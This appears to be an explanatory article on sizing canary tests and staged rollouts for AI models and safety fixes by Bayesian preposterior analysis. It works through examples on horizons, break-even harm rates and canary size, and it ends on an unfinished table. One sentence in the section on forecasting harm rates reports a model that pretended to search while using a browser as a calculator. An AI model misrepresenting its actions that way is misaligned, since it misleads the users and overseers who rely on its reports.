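# How large a canary test should be before a new AI model or safety fix is fully deployed: sizing staged rollouts with preposterior analysis

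## What a canary test decides, and how its worth is computed in advance

A canary test is a limited release of a new version of a software service. A small and usually random share of live users receives the new version while everyone else stays on the current one, called the incumbent. The operator compares the two groups and then decides whether to give everyone the new version. The name comes from the canaries that miners took into coal mines because the birds succumb to dangerous gas sooner than people do. Companies run canary tests on ordinary web software and on AI models, where the new version may be a retrained model or a safety fix such as a stricter filter on harmful answers.

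Suppose a release of an AI model will handle 100 million conversations before the next release replaces it. This total is the horizon, N, the number of conversations that the deployment decision affects. The canary size, n, is the number of conversations that the new version handles before the developer decides whether to deploy it fully. If n is too small, chance differences between the old and new versions' results hide the real difference, and nearly all of the 100 million conversations may go to the worse version. A larger canary makes a mistake less likely, but it exposes more people to a version that may be harmful and leaves fewer to benefit from the decision. Preposterior analysis, a method from Bayesian statistics, quantifies this trade-off before the test begins.

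### Offline evaluation, shadow running and A/B tests

Developers can examine a new version in several ways, which differ in what users see. In an offline evaluation, they run the model on a stored set of prompts and score its answers. Users don't see the answers, so they can't react to them.

Shadow running is a step closer to real use, because the new version answers live requests, although users never see its answers. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes how SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for running machine-learning models, copies incoming requests to the new version and returns only the production version's responses. A test can last from one hour to 30 days, and the default is seven days. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on site reliability (the work of keeping large services running), describes a problem with systems that store state. If the two versions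 share a cache, the copied requests inflate the cache's hit rate and make the performance figures unreliable. With a chatbot, the user's next message also replies to the production version's answer, so shadow running shows how the new model would have handled one turn but not how the conversation would have continued.

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares their average outcomes. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) give the example of a company that emails each of two subject lines to 8,910 of the 59,404 addresses on its list, then sends the better one to the rest. Google calls canarying effectively an A/B testing process, which is statistically correct, though the two usually differ in purpose and scale. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* limits the canary to detecting obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay,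 which would show up even in a small sample, and leaves subtle changes in the metrics to later stages. This division is harder to maintain with AI models, because a harmful release may run without technical problems but give somewhat worse answers. Canaries and A/B tests pose the same sample-size problem whenever the result from a small group decides what everyone gets.

### What published guidance specifies

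Google defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and then evaluating how it did. In its example, a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives would fail only 1% of all traffic if released to a 5% canary instead of to everyone. Google recommends a canary large enough and long enough to represent the full deployment, with a duration that fits the release schedule. A team that releases daily, for example, cannot run week-long canaries one at a time.

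Google's chapter comes closest to a rule about stakes when it limits a canary's size by the service's error budget, the amount of failure the service can incur without missing its reliability target. If the target is 99.9% availability and the service achieves 99.95%, a canary of 0.05% of traffic could fail completely and permanently without the service missing its target. In the running example, that share is 50,000 conversations. This limit caps the harm done within the canary, but it does not depend on how serious a wrong decision afterwards would be, so it cannot determine whether 50,000 conversations are enough to decide on.

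AWS's SageMaker guide *Use canary traffic shifting* mentions a 25% canary, while its sample code sets a 30% canary and a wait of 600 seconds before the remaining traffic moves. The canary can be at most 50%. If an alarm on a chosen metric goes off during the wait, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old version. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* also describes a linear mode, which shifts traffic in more than two steps. In both modes the operator picks the percentage. The software-quality site arc42 puts the usual share at 1–5% and warns that with too few samples an operator will mistake noise for signal.

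These percentages alone don't determine the size of a canary, which depends on both the share of conversations it receives and how long it runs. Suppose the 100 million conversations arrive evenly over 60 days. A 30% canary lasting ten minutes then covers about 3,500 of them, while a 1% canary lasting a week covers about 117,000.

AI laboratories publish less detail. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had done well in such a test, describes offline evaluations and expert spot checks, followed by safety evaluations and then an A/B test with "a small number of our users". OpenAI names the measures it looks at (thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use) but doesn't say how many users the test includes or how long it lasts.

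None of these publishers offers a rule for setting canary size from the number of people affected or the loss from a wrong decision. Google offers partial guidance, advising teams to set canary parameters from the failure rates of their past canaries rather than from hypothetical worst cases. It also fairly warns that teams often put too much effort into modelling, but the basic calculation takes only a few lines.

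### Prior, posterior and preposterior analysis

The effect is the average gain or loss per user, or per conversation, from using the new version instead of the incumbent. Nobody knows the effect before the test, but the operator usually has some idea of what is likely, which can be expressed as a probability distribution called a prior. The prior's mean, m, is the expected effect before testing, and its standard deviation, the prior spread τ, measures how widely the possible effects vary.

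Once results arrive, the operator uses Bayes' theorem to turn the prior into a posterior. This means multiplying the prior probability of each possible effect by the probability of the observed result given that effect, then rescaling the products to sum to 1. An operator who wants the best average outcome releases the new version if the posterior mean is above zero and keeps the incumbent if it is below.

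Preposterior analysis carries out this reasoning before there are any results. The analyst lists the results that a test of a given size could produce and works out, for each one, the posterior and the decision that would follow. The last step is to average the payoffs of those decisions, weighting each by the probability of its result. The improvement over deciding with no test at all is the value of sample information. With the incumbent's payoff set at zero, it is

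V(n) = E[max(0, posterior mean)] − max(0, m),

where E is the average over everything the test might show. V(n) can never be negative, because an operator is free to ignore a test.

The method takes its name and general form from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published in 1961. In the interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Raiffa described how Schlaifer, who had trained as a classical historian, had to teach a business statistics course, read the standard authors, and concluded that they had not addressed a manager's main problem of how to decide under uncertainty. The book sets out that problem as a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment or chooses not to run one, chance determines the result, the decision maker chooses an action, and chance reveals the true state. Schlaifer used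 the term "pre-posterior" for the distribution of the posterior mean as calculated before the data arrive.

Statisticians still divide the work this way. *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity* (Mendelson and Elliott, 2026) follows Dennis Lindley's 1972 formulation, which builds on Raiffa and Schlaifer. In the terminal analysis, statisticians find the best decision for a given set of data, and in the preposterior analysis, they choose the experiment by averaging over the data that might arrive.

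### An example worked by hand

Suppose a new version is good with probability 0.8, in which case it gains 1 per user, and bad with probability 0.2, in which case it loses 5. The unit could be dollars or points on a satisfaction scale. The prior mean is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

and the prior spread is 2.4. An operator who has to decide without a test keeps the incumbent and gets 0, even though four new versions in five are improvements.

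If the operator knew for certain whether each version was good or bad, they would release the good ones and reject the bad ones, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 per user. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 per user, and no real test can be worth more.

A real test makes mistakes. For example, it might raise an alarm for 90% of bad versions and 10% of good ones. In 100 releases of this kind, 80 good and 20 bad, it would pass 72 good versions and 2 bad ones, and raise an alarm for 8 good versions and 18 bad ones.

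- After a pass (74 releases in 100), the probability that the version is bad has fallen from 20% to 2/74, or 2.7%. The posterior mean is (72 × 1 − 2 × 5)/74 = 0.84, so the operator releases.
- After an alarm (26 releases in 100), the probability that the version is bad is 18/26, or 69%. The posterior mean is (8 × 1 − 18 × 5)/26 = −3.15, so the operator keeps the incumbent and gets 0.

Averaging over the two results gives 0.74 × 0.84 + 0.26 × 0 = 0.62. Without the test the operator would get 0, so the test is worth 0.62 per user. Perfect information would be worth 0.18 more. This difference is the deployment loss, which is what users lose when the operator gives them the worse of the two versions. Wrongly rejected good versions account for 0.08 of it (8 in 100, with a loss of 1 each) and wrongly released bad ones for 0.10 (2 in 100, with a loss of 5 each).

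A test can be informative and still have no value if its result never changes the decision. If the alarm went off for 55% of bad versions and 45% of good ones, 44 good and 9 bad versions in every 100 would pass. Releasing those would yield 44 − 45 = −1, so the operator would keep the incumbent whether or not the alarm went off. Here a release is worthwhile only when the probability of a bad version is below one in six, so a canary too small to ever bring the probability below that threshold cannot improve the decision.

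### Charging for the test

The 0.62 leaves out what is lost by running the test. In 1963, the statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton each published a model of medical trials that accounts for this loss. In these models, a fixed number of patients, called the patient horizon, will receive one of two treatments. Some of them take part in a trial, and the rest get whichever treatment looks better at the end. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) explains that half of the trial's patients receive each treatment, so the trial gains nothing over random assignment and the whole benefit comes from the patients treated afterwards. Anscombe looked for the rule with the least expected regret, which is the shortfall compared with knowing from the start which treatment was better.

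The two extremes show why the best size lies in between. The review *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes a trial that enrols every patient there will ever be. Half of them get the inferior treatment, and nobody is left to benefit from the result. If doctors guess without a trial, each patient has the same chance of getting the inferior treatment. For a very small population, the best trial can be tiny. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) consider a total of 100 patients, a standard treatment known to succeed half the time, and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best plan is to give the new treatment to 9 patients and use the results to choose a treatment for the other 91.

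That trial resembles a canary, since the performance of the older option is already well known and only the new one needs testing. The same accounting works for the two-outcome example with conversations as the unit. Each canary conversation costs 0.2 on average, because that is the prior mean, and the N − n conversations that remain each gain V(n):

net gain = (N − n) × V(n) − 0.2 × n.

Suppose a canary of 1 million conversations has the error rates used above, 10% in each direction, and that these rates fall as the canary grows, in the same way as when averaging independent measurements. With N at 100 million, the results are as follows.

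| Canary size (millions) | Error rate in each direction | Value of the test per remaining conversation | Net gain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.33 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.62 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.74 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.79 | 75.1 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.80 | 72.0 |
| 16 | almost 0 | 0.80 | 64.0 |

Of the sizes listed, 4 million is the best. Beyond that, a larger canary removes hardly any more errors, while each additional conversation in it loses a full unit, which is the expected loss of 0.2 plus the gain of 0.8 it would have had after the decision. The 4% share depends entirely on the assumed error rates. A less noisy measure of quality would reach the same accuracy with fewer conversations, so the best size would be smaller.

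The trade-off works the same way when each observation has a price. In *Optimal sample size for the Birnbaum-Saunders distribution under a decision-theoretic approach*, Costa and Santos-Neto (2022) add a price per observation to the expected loss from a wrong estimate. Engineers use this distribution to model the failure times of metals. In one of their settings, the best sample size falls from 651 observations to 23 when the price rises a hundredfold. In some others, the best choice is not to sample at all.

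### Why a significance test leads to a different size

Most textbook advice on sample size comes from significance testing. The analyst starts from the null hypothesis that the two versions perform equally and declares a difference only when the data would be unlikely if that were true. Planning the test means fixing two error rates in advance. By convention the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist is 5%, and the chance of detecting a real difference of some chosen size d is 80%. The number of users needed in each group is then about

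(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²/d²,

where s, the noise, is the standard deviation of the outcome from one user to the next. The horizon does not appear in the formula, and neither does the cost of either mistake.

In the two-outcome example, a test can meet the convention and still be worthless, because the convention ignores how much a bad version loses. A test that meets it, with alarms for 5% of good versions and 80% of bad ones, is worth 0.8 × 0.95 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56 per user. If a bad version loses 50 per user instead of 5, the error rates and the recommended sample size stay the same, but releasing after a pass yields 0.76 − 2.0 = −1.24. The operator would then keep the incumbent whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. At that loss, only a test that lets far fewer bad versions through has any value.

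Leaving out the horizon matters just as much. Feit and Berman used 2,101 past website experiments to estimate how much click rates vary between page designs, then planned a new test for a site expecting 100,000 visitors. The conventional formula, set to detect a 2% relative improvement, gave 18,468 visitors per group. Their own formula for the most profitable size gave 2,284. With the smaller test, the site would pick the worse page 10.0% of the time, against 3.6% with the larger one. It would still get 476 more clicks on average, a modest gain of about 0.7% of all clicks, because most of the mistakes involve pages that are nearly equal.

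The Bayesian calculation can also give a larger test size than the conventional one. Feit and Berman's size grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, whereas the conventional size does not change. For a horizon of 100 million visitors, their formula gives about 77,500 per group, about four times the conventional figure.

Feit and Berman also object that significance testing provides no rule for choosing a version when the result is not significant. In practice, some testers then keep the incumbent, some choose at random and some carry on testing. Feit and Berman further argue that wrongly finding a difference between two equal versions does little harm, because users fare the same with either. They acknowledge that this holds only if switching versions costs nothing; if switching is expensive, the calculation should include that expense with the other costs. Significance testing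 remains the standard in science and medicine, where the aim is often to avoid publishing a false claim and no fixed group of users is waiting for a decision.

Clinical researchers have had the horizon-based alternative for six decades, but Stallard and colleagues report that researchers have very rarely used it. Part of the reason may be that it requires planners to specify a horizon, a prior and a numerical loss for each kind of mistake, which they can avoid doing if they use conventional error rates.

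## Defining the population, the stakes and the costs before choosing a size

A release team can settle most of the inputs to the calculation before anyone uses the new version. The order matters because later inputs depend on earlier ones. For example, the team has to decide whether to count conversations or users before it can estimate the benefit for each one.

### Conversations, users and accounts

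The running example counts conversations, but teams usually assign whole users to the new version. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) distinguishes the randomisation unit, which the experimenter assigns at random, from the analysis unit, over which the experimenter averages the results. When teams randomise by user but analyse by conversation, the observations are not independent, because one user's conversations tend to cover similar subjects and receive similarly harsh or generous ratings.

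Suppose each outcome has variance s², and any two outcomes from the same user have correlation r. The sum of c outcomes from one user then has variance

cs² + c(c − 1)rs² = cs² × [1 + (c − 1)r].

If conversations were independent, the result would be just cs². Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With five conversations per user and a correlation r of 0.2, it is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so a canary of 1 million conversations from 200,000 users carries as much information as about 556,000 independent conversations. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) describes this loss as a smaller effective sample size and measures it with r, the intraclass correlation.

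Keeping the same users in the canary for longer adds less and less information. At r = 0.2, five conversations from one user are worth 2.8 independent ones, fifty are worth 4.6, and no number is worth more than five (1/r). A team that needs more information should add users. Uneven use reduces the information further, because heavy users supply a large share of the data. If half the users have one conversation each and half have nine, the mean is still five but the design effect rises to 2.4.

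Business customers form larger clusters. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that users under one contract must have access to the same features, so the experimenter has to assign each account as a whole. An account with 200 employees and five conversations each supplies 1,000 conversations. Even a correlation of 0.02 between them gives a design effect of 21, so 1 million such conversations carry about as much information as 48,000 independent ones. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends focusing on analyses that treat each cluster as one observation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate r.

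Experimenters can also randomise units smaller than a user. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a social network's news feed in which each user sees a random 5% of posts with the comment box collapsed. Because each user experiences both versions, stable differences between users cancel out. A chatbot team could likewise randomly assign each conversation to the old or new version, but a bad answer in one conversation may change what the user asks in the next, and some chatbots remember earlier conversations, so this design suits one-off tasks better.

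The unit also changes how common a harm appears to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the model, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, reports rates per 100,000 responses, because it samples individual user turns from ChatGPT traffic and grades only the response to each. If conversations average five responses and none contains more than one harmful response, 1 harmful response per 100,000 is equivalent to 5 harmful conversations per 100,000. A team that assigns a loss to each harmful conversation has to make this conversion first.

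### How long a release lasts

The horizon depends on when the developer will next make the same decision. For websites, Feit and Berman count the expected traffic "for some period after the test", but don't say how long that period should be. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the time until the decision maker would reassess the choice. In medicine that can be many years. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, a study of testing whether patients are really allergic to penicillin, counts the 79,877 patients who would be eligible over the next ten years.

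AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic's *Release notes* record six launches in the company's Opus line of Claude models between 24 November 2025 and 22 September 2026, at intervals of 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 60. Launches of the smaller Sonnet models were 141, 133 and 90 days apart. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.4 Thinking to 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, and its *ChatGPT release notes* date GPT-5.5 to 23 April. OpenAI also changes models between launches. It adjusted the style or content of its Instant models' answers four times between 22 January and 16 March 2026.

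At the running example's pace of 100 million conversations in 60 days, or about 1.67 million a day, these intervals imply the following horizons.

| Releases | Days between releases | Horizon (millions of conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 | 42 to 73 | 70 to 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | 90 to 141 | 150 to 235 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 and 77 | 82 and 128 |
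| Changes to GPT Instant models, January to March 2026 | 13 to 21 | 22 to 35 |

Which row applies depends on the decision. A change of tone lasts only until the next one, but developers may carry a safety filter over into several later models, which gives it a longer horizon than the model it first protected. Old versions also remain in use after a successor appears. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 30 November 2026 as the date Sonnet 4.5 would be retired from the company's developer service, more than nine months after the launch of Sonnet 4.6. A team whose old versions stay in use this way should add up the traffic it expects on each day, including the days after the next launch.

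Developers sometimes withdraw a release within days. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it 19 days later. If monitoring reliably catches bad releases, a wrong decision to deploy affects fewer conversations than a wrong decision to reject, because the rejection may last for the whole release cycle. The team can then use a separate horizon for each mistake.

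### The break-even rate

To decide whether a new version is better, the team has to put its benefits and harms on one scale. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, also require a common unit for the cost of a test and the loss from a wrong choice, so that the two can be added. The unit is often money, but they note that a medical trial could count patients, comparing those who receive the worse treatment during the trial with those who would receive it afterwards.

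Let b be the benefit per conversation that the new version adds, after subtracting the cost of any additional wrongful refusals. Let h₀ and h₁ be the rates of harmful events under the incumbent and the new version, and L the cost of one such event. The effect of switching is then

b − L × (h₁ − h₀).

Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate, the value of h₁ at which the benefits of the new version exactly offset its harms:

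h* = h₀ + b/L.

The benefit is hard to measure, but surveys provide a starting point. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money US adults would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median $11.40. If we assume a user has 50 conversations a month, the mean comes to about $2.50 per conversation. A new version that makes each conversation 1% more valuable would then add about 2.5 cents per conversation.

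Suppose it also wrongly refuses four more conversations in every 1,000, and each refusal costs the user half the value of a conversation, or $1.25. The extra refusals cost an average of 0.5 cents per conversation, which reduces b to 2 cents. If the incumbent causes 3 harmful events per 100,000 conversations and each costs $1,000, then b/L is 2 per 100,000 and the break-even rate is 5 per 100,000. Over 100 million conversations, a version at the break-even rate would cause 2,000 more harmful events than the incumbent, costing $2 million, the same as the added benefit.

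Using the median instead of the mean would lower b to 0.18 cents and the break-even rate to 3.2. The mean is right for calculating a total because a few people who value chatbots highly account for much of the benefit. But both figures measure the loss of all chatbots, and a 1% improvement in one chatbot could be worth more or less than 1% of that loss.

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those deployments. A team should therefore measure the incumbent's harm rate, h₀, among the incumbent's users while the canary is running, rather than take it from last month's records.

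Forecasts of the new version's rate are useful but can't yet replace a live test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had candidate models answer stored conversations and compared the resulting rates with those seen after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. That behaviour was mild: the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. For a more serious harm, the same error would put the forecast below a break-even rate of 5 per 100,000 when the true rate was well above it.

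The same prices apply to safety fixes. If a harmful event costs $1,000 and a wrongful refusal $1.25, a filter is worth having as long as it causes fewer than 800 wrongful refusals for each event it prevents. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. About two months later, a revised filter cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, a filter is worth having even if it causes almost 800 million wrongful refusals for each catastrophe it prevents, so the decision depends almost entirely on the assumed cost of a catastrophe, which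 nobody can estimate well.

### Harms that should not have a price

Many people would also object to the whole exercise because some harms, such as a death or help with a biological weapon, seem wrong to trade against small conveniences, however many people enjoy them. In the example, a benefit of 2 cents in each of 100 million conversations outweighs any increase of fewer than 2,000 harmful events. If those events were suicides, few people would accept the exchange. Health services openly make comparable exchanges. Chick and colleagues cite the conversions between money and healthy years of life that inform decisions about new drugs in England. But those exchanges mostly trade one patient's health against another's.

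A release team can set a hard limit on harm instead of putting a price on it. Chick and colleagues describe a family of methods that use as little testing as possible while keeping the expected loss from a wrong choice below a fixed bound. Similarly, a team could rule out any version with more than 4 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, whatever its benefits, and then compare the remaining versions on their other merits.

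A limit still involves a trade-off. A team that stops at 4 events per 100,000, when the incumbent already causes 3, accepts one more event for every $2,000 of benefit, and it refuses to accept more even if an event is priced below $2,000. Chick and colleagues also ask whether a fixed standard of error should stay the same whether an observation costs a hundredth of a cent or $100,000. Still, a team can defend a limit in public without putting a price on a life, so a limit is the better choice for the most serious harms. A price is easier to use for ordinary harms, such as wrong advice about a refund.

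The team also needs a way to check the limit. OpenAI says its simulated deployments cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A team with a stricter limit needs other evidence to enforce it, such as the results of experts' attempts to provoke the behaviour.

### What the test costs

The most obvious cost of a canary is exposure to a version that may be worse. In the two-outcome example, this cost was 0.2 per conversation. If the prior mean is positive, exposure helps on average, though some versions will still do harm.

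Those outside the canary may also lose by waiting. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of a bladder test, distinguishes the financial cost of research from the opportunity cost of delaying action on a recommendation. The opportunity cost disappears when the operator serves each unit only once and can postpone doing so. In Feit and Berman's email example, the people outside the test get the better subject line a little later and lose almost nothing.

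Chatbot users return daily, and everyone outside the canary uses the incumbent until the test ends. Dymock and colleagues include this in their calculation by adding up what the population gains under its current treatments while the study runs, and then what it gains after the decision. If a service handles a conversations a day and the canary lasts d days, the net gain in the two-outcome example becomes

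(N − ad) × V(n) − 0.2 × n.

The best canary in that example had 4 million conversations and a net gain of 75.1 million. At 1.67 million conversations a day, a canary that gets 50% of traffic reaches 4 million in just under five days, and the net gain falls slightly, to 71.9 million. A canary that gets 10% needs 24 days. By then, 36 million other conversations have taken place on the incumbent, and the net gain is only 46.6 million. Two canaries of the same size can therefore have very different net gains. When the new version is a safety fix, users still on the incumbent also remain exposed to the harm the fix would prevent.

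Returning users also change the exposure cost. A canary of 4 million conversations could involve 800,000 people with five conversations each or 80,000 people with fifty. The total harm is the same if every conversation adds the same amount, but if harm compounds with repeated use, as emotional dependence on a chatbot may, the smaller group could suffer more in total. The smaller group would also provide less information because of the design effect.

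Staff and computing make up the rest. Dymock and colleagues use a fixed start-up cost plus a constant cost per participant. The penicillin study estimates £1.76 million for a trial with 769 participants and £2.37 million for one with 1,267. Under this model, those estimates imply about £0.8 million to set up the trial and £1,200 for each participant. A canary costs far less per conversation, because the users would have had their conversations anyway. The main additional expense is grading the answers, which Williams and colleagues did with another AI model. At an assumed 1 cent each, grading all 4 million conversations would cost $40,000, and a team could grade a random sample for less.

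Fixed costs matter most when few people will benefit. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* works through a case in which setting up the trial costs $1 million and the new treatment looks promising from the start. If fewer than 3,000 patients stand to benefit, the regulator should skip the trial and approve the treatment on prior evidence. Similarly, a canary test of an AI tool for one company's staff might not justify its set-up cost.

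Feit and Berman set aside switching costs, which arise, for example, when business customers have to rewrite their software. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) describes models with a fixed cost for each observation and each wrong decision, whatever the size of the error. Such models suit a one-time switching cost better than a loss that recurs with every conversation. In the paper's simulations, stopping a test once the expected loss was small gave the lowest regret only when there was almost no cost to releasing a version that had no effect.

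### Whose gains and losses count

So far the example has counted users' gains and losses. A firm that counts only its own can reach a different answer from the same data. Health economists face the same choice, and Dymock and colleagues let the analyst measure costs and benefits either for whoever pays for the care or for society as a whole.

Firms receive only a small part of what their users gain. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. Four leading providers earned about $7 billion in US revenue from it that year, or 7 cents for each dollar their users gained. If the same ratio held for an improvement worth 2 cents to the user, the firm would receive 0.14 cents. The costs per event below are assumptions, and the incumbent's rate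 is again 3 per 100,000.

| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit per conversation | Cost per harmful event | Break-even rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, with few legal claims | 0.14 cents | $20 | 10 |
| The firm, with frequent legal claims | 0.14 cents | $500 | 3.3 |
| Users | 2 cents | $1,000 | 5 |
| Users and third parties | 2 cents | $4,000 | 3.5 |

If a new version causes 8 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, then over 100 million conversations a firm that faces few legal claims would gain $40,000 by releasing it, while users would lose $3 million.

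Lawsuits move some of the users' losses onto the firm. OpenAI has reported that a court combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In the table, frequent claims make the firm more cautious than its users would want, because it bears half the loss from each event but receives little of the benefit. Liability therefore brings the firm's break-even rate close to the users' only if the firm's share of the losses is close to its share of the gains.

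Third parties include the victims of fraud that a chatbot helped write, and the fourth row adds $3,000 per event for them. Their losses are the easiest to overlook, because the fraudster may well rate the conversation highly. Comparing canary users with everyone else can also miss effects that spread between people. In simulations of a social network, *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that a test that assigns individual users captures only part of a full launch's effect, and that running the test longer does not help. To include these losses, the team has to look for evidence outside the canary, such as complaints from people who never used the service.

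## Canary size when the question is average quality

Suppose a release team wants to know whether a new model resolves users' requests more often than the incumbent. Each conversation scores 1 if the model resolves the request and 0 if it doesn't. The incumbent succeeds about half the time, a rate the team knows well from millions of past conversations. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the noise s is 0.5.

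The team expects the new version to be neither better nor worse on average, so m = 0. Past releases suggest that a difference of about one percentage point in either direction is typical, so the prior spread τ is 0.01. If the possible effects follow a normal distribution, a short formula gives the best canary size.

### One uncertain version against a known incumbent

A canary of n conversations estimates the effect with a variance of s²/n. To get the posterior mean, the team multiplies this estimate by n/(n + k), where k = s²/τ². In the example, k is 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500, so the prior carries as much weight as 2,500 conversations. If a canary of that size does 2 points better than the incumbent, the posterior mean is a 1-point improvement.

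Before the test, nobody knows what the posterior mean will be, but its distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ√(n/(n + k)). The team will release the new version only if the posterior mean is positive. The average of a zero-mean normal variable, counting negative values as zero, is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The value of the test per remaining conversation is therefore

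V(n) = 0.4 × τ × √(n/(n + k)).

Because m is zero, the canary's own conversations turn out no better or worse on average than they would have on the incumbent. They cost something only because they come too early to benefit from the decision. The team should therefore maximise

(N − n) × √(n/(n + k)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2n² + 3kn = kN, and the positive solution is

n* = √(kN/2 + (3k/4)²) − 3k/4.

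The table applies this to five horizons. The attainable gain is what the team would get if it knew from the start which version was better. For 100 million conversations, that is about 399,000 more resolved requests than if everyone stayed on the incumbent.

| Horizon (conversations) | Best canary | Share of horizon | Chance of choosing the worse version | Share of attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
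| 10,000 | 2,100 | 21% | 26% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 9,500 | 9.5% | 15% | 19% |
| 1 million | 33,500 | 3.4% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| 10 million | 110,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 352,000 | 0.35% | 2.7% | 0.70% |

No fixed percentage suits all of these horizons. A 5% canary would be about a quarter of the best size for a horizon of 10,000 and 14 times the best size for 100 million. At 100 million, it would lose 5% of the attainable gain, compared with 0.7% at the best size, which means about 17,000 fewer resolved requests.

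### Why the size grows with the square root of the horizon

For large horizons, the formula is close to (s/τ) × √(N/2), so a horizon 100 times as long needs a canary only ten times as large. A longer horizon makes the decision matter more, but each additional canary conversation reduces the remaining uncertainty by less than the one before.

The square-root rule also holds when outcomes are successes or failures rather than normally distributed. *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis* (Cheng, Su and Berry, 2003) derives it for two-stage trials in which the patients remaining after the first stage are treated in the second. The rule holds whether doctors already know one treatment's success rate or neither. With three stages and one known treatment, the best first-stage size grows only with the cube root of N.

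Stallard and colleagues extended the square-root result to a wide family of outcomes, including counts, and to benefits that do not rise linearly with the success rate. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* reports nearly the same growth for populations of up to 10 million, using a model that also includes the cost of setting up the trial.

Stallard and colleagues' work also helps a team that doesn't know when its next release will be ready. If the chance of replacement is the same at every moment, the square-root rule still holds with the expected horizon in place of N. A team whose releases last from 42 to 73 days can therefore start from the average.

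At the other extreme, when the horizon is short or the outcomes are very noisy, the best share approaches but never exceeds one third. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, prove that the same ceiling applies to tests that split users equally between two versions, whatever the true effect and noise. They too find that the best share falls as the population grows. When the true difference is 5% of the outcomes' combined standard deviation, the best test uses 32% of a population of 500 but only 13% of a population of 20,000.

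### Ratings, repeat users and the share of traffic

The formula counts measured outcomes. If the team relies on users' ratings and only one conversation in 100 is rated, 100 million conversations yield 1 million ratings. The best canary collects 33,500 of these, which takes 3.4 million conversations, almost ten times as many as before. The share of the attainable gain that is lost also rises from 0.7% to 6.8%, so it may be worth paying to grade more conversations.

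Correlation between conversations from the same user has a smaller effect. It multiplies s², and therefore k, by the design effect. With the earlier design effect of 1.8, the best canary size for 100 million conversations rises from 352,000 to 471,000.

The calculation also has to include the cost of delay for everyone outside the canary. If the canary receives a share f of traffic, n/f conversations go by before it finishes, and the quantity to maximise becomes

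(N − n/f) × √(n/(n + k)).

Factoring out 1/f leaves the original problem with fN in place of N. A canary with 10% of traffic should therefore be sized for a horizon of 10 million conversations instead of 100 million. The results below use the running example's pace of 1.67 million conversations a day.

| Share of traffic | Best canary | Duration | Share of attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
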